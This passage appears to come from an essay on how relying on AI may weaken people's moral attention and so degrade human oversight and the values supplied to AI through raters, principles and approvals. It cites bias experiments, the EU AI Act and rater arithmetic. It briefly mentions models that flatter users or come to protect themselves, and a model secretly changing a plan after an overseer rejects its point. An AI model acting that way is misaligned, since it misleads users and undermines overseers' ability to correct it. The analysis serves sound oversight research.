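A nurse who can tell for herself when relatives need help can catch some of those the AI system misses. Suppose 100 relatives a year need help and the system finds 90 of them. If the nurse finds 80% of the other 10, together they find 98. If her skill halves and she finds only 40%, they find 94. With a system that finds 99, the same loss of skill would mean missing only 0.4 more relatives a year. These figures may overstate how much she helps, because a husband who hides his fear well may fool both her and the system.

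This reason therefore nearly disappears for individual users as AI improves, but not for everyone. Somebody has to check whether the system notices 99 frightened relatives in 100, and that takes people who can recognise a frightened relative without its help. Howell points out that people can rely on others' word that an expert is trustworthy. A small group of skilled assessors might therefore be enough, much as drivers depend on engineers who can tell whether a satnav is wrong.

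Users may also need the skill when the AI isn't there. Schuster and Lazar observe that people who always navigate with Google Maps are more likely to get lost when the phone's battery dies. Even a perfectly accurate system can't help when nobody is running it. The nurse may meet the husband in a corridor, or see her own mother struggling at home. An AI system could cover those moments only by watching or listening almost everywhere, which many people would reasonably refuse.

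How much users should practise without the AI depends on how often it is unavailable. Suppose a nurse notices 80% of patients' relatives who are in trouble if she stays in practice and 60% if she doesn't, while the system notices 95% but is unavailable for one patient in ten. If she relies on it whenever she can, 91.5% of these relatives get help. If she also works alone on a tenth of the patients it could have covered, to stay in practice, the figure rises slightly to about 92.2%. If the system is unavailable for only one patient in twenty, relying on it gives 93.3% and practising gives 92.8%. She can avoid this loss by having the system check her practice cases before the patients go home, so that practice takes some of her time without putting anyone at extra risk.

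Relationships give users a reason to notice what matters themselves, even if the AI is always right and always available, because part of what people want from a parent, partner or close friend is to be noticed by them. This reason applies to fewer situations, though. A job applicant who faces an unfair question on a form wants it removed and has little reason to care who or what noticed it, so the comparison with satellite navigation works well for that kind of task.

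The nurse's case is somewhere in between. The husband mainly needs sleep and some help at night. He would be foolish to prefer an attentive nurse who misses a fifth of the people in his position to a less attentive one whose software misses hardly any. But he may also be comforted if the nurse sits down with him because she saw his face, and not because an alert prompted her.

Even between friends, the value of noticing unaided can be outweighed. The depressed woman would like her friend to notice by himself that she is unhappy, but if he isn't going to, she may still prefer that his phone tell him. Howell similarly says that it may be better to reach moral beliefs without deferring, though the risk of acting wrongly almost always matters more.

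## What does this mean for people who oversee AI or supply its values?

If a nurse stops noticing frightened relatives, her own patients' families suffer, and families on other wards may suffer too if the hospital uses her ratings and approvals to improve its discharge software. AI developers hope to build *aligned systems*, which act on the values and intentions of the people they should serve. But people have to express those values, and they can't express a concern that hasn't occurred to them. A system could therefore do exactly what the nurse asked and still leave the husband without help.

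### Where people's values enter

Many AI models learn partly from preference data. Raters choose the better of two responses, and a preference model trained on their choices scores the main model's responses. A rater might compare two hospital discharge plans, one tidy and the other clumsier but with a carer for the first few nights. If she hasn't noticed that the patient's husband is exhausted, she will choose the tidy plan. The developer can't tell from the data whether she overlooked his exhaustion or decided that tidiness mattered more. Nobody asks her again a month later, when the plan's effect on him would be clearer, and Sharma and colleagues note that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences.

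Developers also write down principles for their models, as Askell and Carlsmith do for Anthropic's model in *Claude's Constitution*. One of their examples is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. Whoever wrote such a rule would probably be thinking of people in danger and might overlook those who only want someone to listen. Askell and Carlsmith fear that a model trained on it could come to care more about protecting itself than about helping the user. They therefore mostly explain what matters and let the model use its judgment, which may let it handle cases they didn't foresee. They accept that judgment is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate. Checking it also takes more moral attention, because an inspector can spot a broken rule without understanding why the rule exists.

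Public consultation brings in more people, so one person may raise what another misses. But the organisers choose the questions, and participants usually react to statements somebody has already written. If nobody who has nursed a sick husband or wife takes part, carers' exhaustion may never come up, and the result will still look like the public's considered view.

Users supply values through their instructions. A nurse might tell the software to keep every plan to one page and leave out anything that isn't medical. The software then drops the paragraph about the husband. She can reverse the instruction in seconds, but only if she realises what it removed.

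Finally, people approve or reject what a system proposes, which is often the last chance to catch an omission before it affects someone. If the hospital later trains the system on approved plans, the system also learns from the nurse's signature that the plan was good.

Mistakes are easier to find in published principles than in preference data. Anyone can read the principles and complain that they leave out carers, but an omission in preference data is spread over thousands of choices that each look reasonable.

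### Do people correct biased advice?

Researchers have tested approval more than the other routes, mostly with decisions about jobs, loans and bail. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public acted as "applicants" by adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if the chosen applicants had done well.

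Some professionals decided alone, while others saw grades from one of two AIs. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" AI used both, and strongly favoured men and, somewhat less strongly, Germans. Professionals who saw grades were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men.

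The professionals didn't follow either AI closely, however. Even when one applicant had a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore see little sign of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking, and describe the professionals as averse to algorithms. Even so, the AIs' weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination.

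In its summary of the experiment, the European Commission (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim, but it doesn't show that the professionals failed to notice anything. The researchers told those using the generic AI that it took account of gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Most professionals would also have earned more by following either AI, and their task was to pick good applicants, not to prevent discrimination. Those who later took part in interviews and workshops tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. So the experiment is mostly about how people weigh fairness and whether they feel responsible for it.

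*No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington study by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, comes closer to testing what people notice, because participants didn't know it was about bias. The study asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés. For each set of five candidates, they had four minutes to choose three. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Participants who rejected the fifth therefore had to choose more candidates from one group than from the other.

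Participants saw one set of candidates without AI and the others with simulated AI recommendations. For high-status jobs, they favoured the White candidates 49% of the time without AI, 90% when the AI recommended only the White candidates, and 9% when it recommended only the other two. Distrusting the AI gave people limited protection from its influence. Even among those who thought its recommendations were poor, the chance of favouring White candidates for these jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when it recommended only the others.

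The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that any awareness of the bias wasn't strong enough to cancel its effect, since people followed severely biased advice around 90% of the time rather than nearly always. But a participant who departed from the advice may just have liked another résumé better. Using the AI as a tiebreaker between equally good candidates was also fairly reasonable.

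Participants had little chance to notice the bias. Each saw at most one set with the most severe bias, in which the AI recommended two people of the same race, and that could easily have been a coincidence. Discrimination often shows up only in a pattern of decisions, so a recruiter who approves one shortlist at a time may miss it however attentive she is. An employer who wants her to catch it has to show her totals across shortlists.

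Wilson and colleagues also looked at whether taking a test of unconscious racial associations before screening would help people. Choices that went against stereotypes seemed to become about 13 percentage points more common, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Evidence from actual recruiting is more favourable to human judgment. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared candidate lists on a recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than AI matching alone did, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. The recruiters may not have been thinking about fairness, so this isn't direct evidence of moral attention. But it suggests that people contribute more when they look for candidates themselves than when they react to a list.

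A better AI system could make it harder for overseers to stay attentive. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people who work with a more accurate system have less reason to make an effort, so the combined performance of person and machine could fall as the machine improves. If a system makes one mistake in a thousand cases, an overseer has to stay alert through the 999 correct ones to catch it.

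### When a number changes the weights

An overseer can notice every relevant feature of a case and still give some the wrong weight. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) tests whether an algorithm can change the weight people give each feature without recommending anything.

They recruited 2,140 people online in the United States. About half decided which defendants to keep in jail until trial, and the rest decided which applicants should get a government loan for home improvements. Both decisions require balancing risk against other concerns. A defendant who goes free may miss his trial or commit a crime, but jail takes away his liberty. An applicant may not repay the loan, but the loans are meant to help people whom banks turn away. Some participants saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk, from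 0% to 100%, and others didn't.

If people who see risk scores reject more applicants, they may think the applicants are riskier, or they may have started to care more about risk. To separate these explanations, Green and Chen had a quarter of the participants estimate each person's risk while the others made the decisions. This let them compare decisions about people with the same estimated risk.

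| Loan applicants | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated risk of default | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Applications rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Chance of rejection at an estimated risk of 30% | 8.7% | 18.8% |

The score made applicants look much less risky, but participants rejected just as many. The odds of rejection for an applicant with a given estimated risk roughly doubled. In the jail decisions, participants who saw the score also gave risk more weight, treating low-risk defendants more leniently and high-risk defendants more harshly.

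Green and Chen simulated the effects of these changes in weight. Compared with better predictions alone, the changes raised the share of loans rejected by 8.3 percentage points. They also widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants by 1.9 points, although fewer people in both groups went to jail.

Participants didn't seem to realise that their priorities had changed. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't. An agency that asked its staff whether the software had affected their priorities would probably hear that it hadn't.

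The participants weren't judges or loan officers, who might react differently. Green and Chen also didn't ask the decision-makers to estimate risk, because doing so would have drawn their attention to it. They used estimates from other people, who earned a bonus for accuracy and may have relied on the score more than the decision-makers did. If the decision-makers partly ignored the score, they would look more cautious than they were. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the loan results imply that rejections rose by about 7 points even for applicants whose estimated risk the score hadn't changed.

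Of these oversight experiments, this one is the most relevant to moral attention, because it measures the weight people give to what they know. It doesn't show a carry-over effect, since no one made further decisions after the score was removed. But it suggests that a hospital should be careful about which numbers it displays. If the discharge software shows each patient's risk of returning within thirty days, a nurse may gradually give that risk more weight than the husband's exhaustion, which has no number.

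### What European law requires

According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 14*, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

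Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to the European Commission, it will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products that already have their own safety rules from 2 August 2028.

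The article concerns what overseers are able to do, not what they actually catch. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment already had much of what it requires, but the AI still changed whom they chose. They knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, saw how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, and were free to ignore the grades.

Awareness of automation bias also protects people only from relying on bad recommendations. Green and Chen's participants saw an estimate, usually more accurate than their own, rather than a recommendation, and it changed what they cared about. A loan officer could check every score carefully and still become more cautious than the scheme's designers intend.

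Companies could use the delay to test whether their overseers notice problems, by planting cases with a hidden moral issue among the ordinary ones. They could also train the overseers. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a three-hour course for engineers and ethics reviewers in which identifying ethical issues is the first of four skills. Participants use a checklist, but the trainers tell them that it is incomplete, and groups of up to seven debate which issues are serious. This should reduce the risk that participants just tick boxes instead of looking for issues themselves.

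Prégent and Grinbaum note that practitioners may feel fairly confident about recognising ethical concerns but often don't know what to do about them. Their course therefore devotes much of its material to practical remedies. But that confidence may be misplaced, because people can't count the concerns they missed. Testing participants before and after the course on cases with hidden ethical issues would show whether more of its three hours should go to recognising them.

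### Recording what people attend to

One method of supplying values to AI depends directly on moral attention. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They wanted something more informative than a vote for or against a response, and more specific than a word such as "compassion". They treat a value as a way of choosing, which can be described by listing what a person pays attention to when she chooses well.

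Their method, moral graph elicitation, works roughly like this:

1. A participant reads a difficult request that someone might send to a chatbot, such as a request for advice about an abortion, and says how the chatbot should respond.
2. An AI interviewer asks what she would pay attention to in choosing a good response, and tries to get past slogans and general rules.
3. It puts her answers on a "values card", which she can correct. For the discharge plan, a card might list "signs that a carer is more tired than he admits" and "what the couple are afraid will happen at night".
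4. Participants then read about someone who used to act on one card and now acts on another, and say whether that person has become wiser.
5. These answers link the cards into a graph, and the cards that many people consider wiser should guide the model in that kind of situation.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried the method with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. About 89% of participants felt that the process had represented them well. This figure measures satisfaction, and people could feel well represented by a card that left out something important if they hadn't thought of it themselves.

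A decline in moral attention would harm this method, but the harm would be easier to see than in ordinary preference data. If participants no longer think about carers, no card will mention them. Because the cards are short and readable, a nurse who looked through them could see that carers were missing. The AI interviewer is a further risk, because it writes the first draft of each card. A participant who reads a fluent summary of her values may accept it before she has finished working out what they are.

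The fourth step offers some protection because it is easier to recognise that a consideration matters after someone has pointed it out than to think of it unprompted. In the trial, cards from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often rose to the top even though the researchers hadn't named anyone as an expert. One retired nurse who remembers what exhausted husbands look like could therefore influence the whole graph, provided that the other participants can still recognise that her point matters.

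### Would more raters help?

Developers can also guard against one person's lapses by asking several people. Suppose three raters read a case that contains a moral issue, and each notices it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of them notice it is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each rater notices the issue 80% of the time, this gives 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so a majority catches it 89.6% of the time. At 50%, the formula gives 0.125 + 0.375 = 0.5, the same as one person. At 40%, a majority catches the issue only 35.2% of the time, less often than one person would, and adding more raters lowers that rate further. A majority vote therefore magnifies a loss of attention. If AI use halved each rater's chance of noticing the issue from 80% to 40%, the panel's chance would fall by more than half.

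The calculation also assumes that the raters miss things independently, which isn't true if they all work from the same source. If they all read an AI summary that leaves out the issue in 30% of cases, no number of raters can catch it more than 70% of the time. If each of three raters notices 80% of the issues the summary mentions, a majority will catch the issue in 62.7% of cases (0.7 × 0.896).

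A developer may not discover this by checking how often the raters agree, because if all three missed an issue, their agreement would look like good evidence that nothing was wrong. With full records, all three would miss a real issue only 0.8% of the time. With the summary, they would all miss it 30.6% of the time, and about 98% of those failures would come from the summary.

It helps to give one rater the full record, but only if the developer also changes how it counts the answers:

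| What the three raters read | Issue caught if two must notice it | Issue caught if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| All read the full record | 89.6% | 99.2% |
| All read the AI summary | 62.7% | 69.4% |
| Two read the summary, one reads the full record | 62.7% | 93.4% |

In the last row, the rater with the full record often sees something the others couldn't. Under majority rule they outvote her, so her extra reading doesn't affect the result.

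Acting on a single flag produces more false alarms than waiting for a majority. If each rater also wrongly flags 20% of harmless cases, a majority wrongly flags 10.4% of them, while at least one rater flags 48.8%. A sensible compromise is to treat a single flag as a reason for a second look. The rater could explain what she saw, and the others could then judge whether it matters, much as participants do when they compare values cards.

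The same reasoning applies to Article 14, which generally requires two people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. The second person adds much less if both start from the same misleading output. Hospitals also cannot rely on comparing themselves with one another. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, organisations in the same sector may buy the same AI systems and so share the same blind spots.

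### Could the loss feed on itself?

These problems could form a loop. Nurses who rely on AI summaries might notice less and so give high ratings to plans that ignore relatives. If developers trained the next version on those ratings, it would mention relatives less often, and nurses who used it would have even fewer occasions to think about them. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a related loop, also hypothetical, that doesn't involve training. In it, people who rely on AI lose skill and motivation, and so become worse at judging when to trust it.

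| Link | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI weakens people's unaided moral attention | Mixed results from colonoscopy, and short experiments on arithmetic and reading | Any direct test |
| People with weaker attention give poorer feedback | Likely almost by definition, since raters can't reward what they don't notice | A comparison of ratings from more and less morally sensitive people |
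| Poorer feedback produces systems that mention less | Human feedback shapes models and can make them flatter users | A test of whether it makes them leave out moral considerations |
| Systems that mention less lead users to notice less | People who used Farsight, which shows possible harms, listed more harms afterwards | A test of the opposite case, over months |

The first link is the most important and the least certain. If it doesn't hold, the other links explain only how existing blind spots spread, which is a problem but not one that gets worse by itself.

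Some evidence on the third link is mildly reassuring. Users tend to approve of potentially disempowering responses, but the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested barely favoured them. They also found that, between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common in conversations that Claude users rated. This increase is consistent with the loop, but the researchers can't say why it happened, and a change in which users chose to give ratings could explain it.

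Even if every link in the loop is real, the decline could level off. Suppose raters' noticing falls by 10 percentage points, which lowers the share of issues the next system mentions by 5 points, which in turn lowers people's noticing by another 2 points. If each further drop in noticing is also a fifth of the one before, the total loss is 10 + 2 + 0.4 + …, or 12.5 points. If each drop were half the one before, the total would be 20 points. The loss would grow without limit, until there was nothing left to lose, only if each drop were at least as large as the one before. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so it isn't known whether the loop would add a little to the original loss or make it several times larger.

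The loop also requires that the people whose attention weakens be the ones who supply the values. A nurse's thumbs up may have little influence compared with the work of specialist raters. Developers also use written principles to generate training examples, as Sharma and colleagues note. This makes developers depend less on ordinary users and more on a few authors, who probably use AI a great deal. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that several Claude models contributed to Claude's constitution. The models may well have pointed out things that the human authors had missed. But if the authors and the models overlook the same things, the document can pass those omissions on to the next model.

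### Ways to interrupt it

An AI system could ask people about what they missed. For example, before a rater chooses the tidy plan, it could ask her how the husband will manage at night. Current models can find most of the moral features in a case when asked, so they could probably catch many such lapses. This works less well for blind spots that the model learned from its raters. A developer could reduce that risk by using another company's model to ask the questions, though rival models learn from much of the same text and may share some of the blind spots.

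The system should also be able to tell people things they don't want to hear. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct it, even when it is confident that it is right, because its training may have left it with mistaken values. They add that this doesn't mean blind obedience. A model could therefore tell an overseer that she has overlooked the husband, but it should not secretly change the plan after she rejects the point. This restriction seems right while nobody can verify a model's values, but human correction is a good safeguard only to the extent that people notice what needs correcting, and the overseer may not be paying attention.

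Another reply is that raters can read the original record and write down what matters before seeing the AI's summary or another rater's opinion. This removes the 70% ceiling and makes the raters' mistakes more independent. It also gives them practice and lets the developer check whether their unaided lists get shorter from year to year. Unaided judgment is slow, though the developer could reserve it for a random sample of cases. It won't restore an ability that raters have already lost or help new raters who never acquired it. For them, the sample would need to include feedback from people who know the work, such as experienced nurses or patients' families.

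A more ambitious reply from philosophers and AI researchers is that an AI system shouldn't treat people's present judgments as final. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that a very capable AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. Under this scheme, a rater's failure to notice the husband would do little harm, because the system would try to work out what she would have chosen if she had noticed him.

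This answers the objection in principle, but the system still has to work out what a more attentive version of the rater would care about. More information may not be enough. Murdoch's Julius King already sees other people accurately, and a better-informed Julius might only be crueller. The idealised rater must also give things due weight, and someone has to say what that means or show the system examples. The best examples probably come from people who attend well now, such as a nurse who can explain why she sat down with a frightened man instead of finishing her paperwork. If fewer people can do that in twenty years, the system will have less to learn from, unless someone has recorded what people like her noticed.

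Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman's graph is a modest version of the same idea, because it records which changes in attention people regard as progress. Developers can also keep written principles open to revision. Askell and Carlsmith call theirs "a perpetual work in progress" and expect parts of it to look mistaken later. The people best placed to spot those mistakes may be those the system has failed, such as the husband, who knows what the discharge plan left out. A hospital could phone families a week later, ask what they had needed, and send the answers to the developer. This feedback wouldn't depend on what the nurses noticed.
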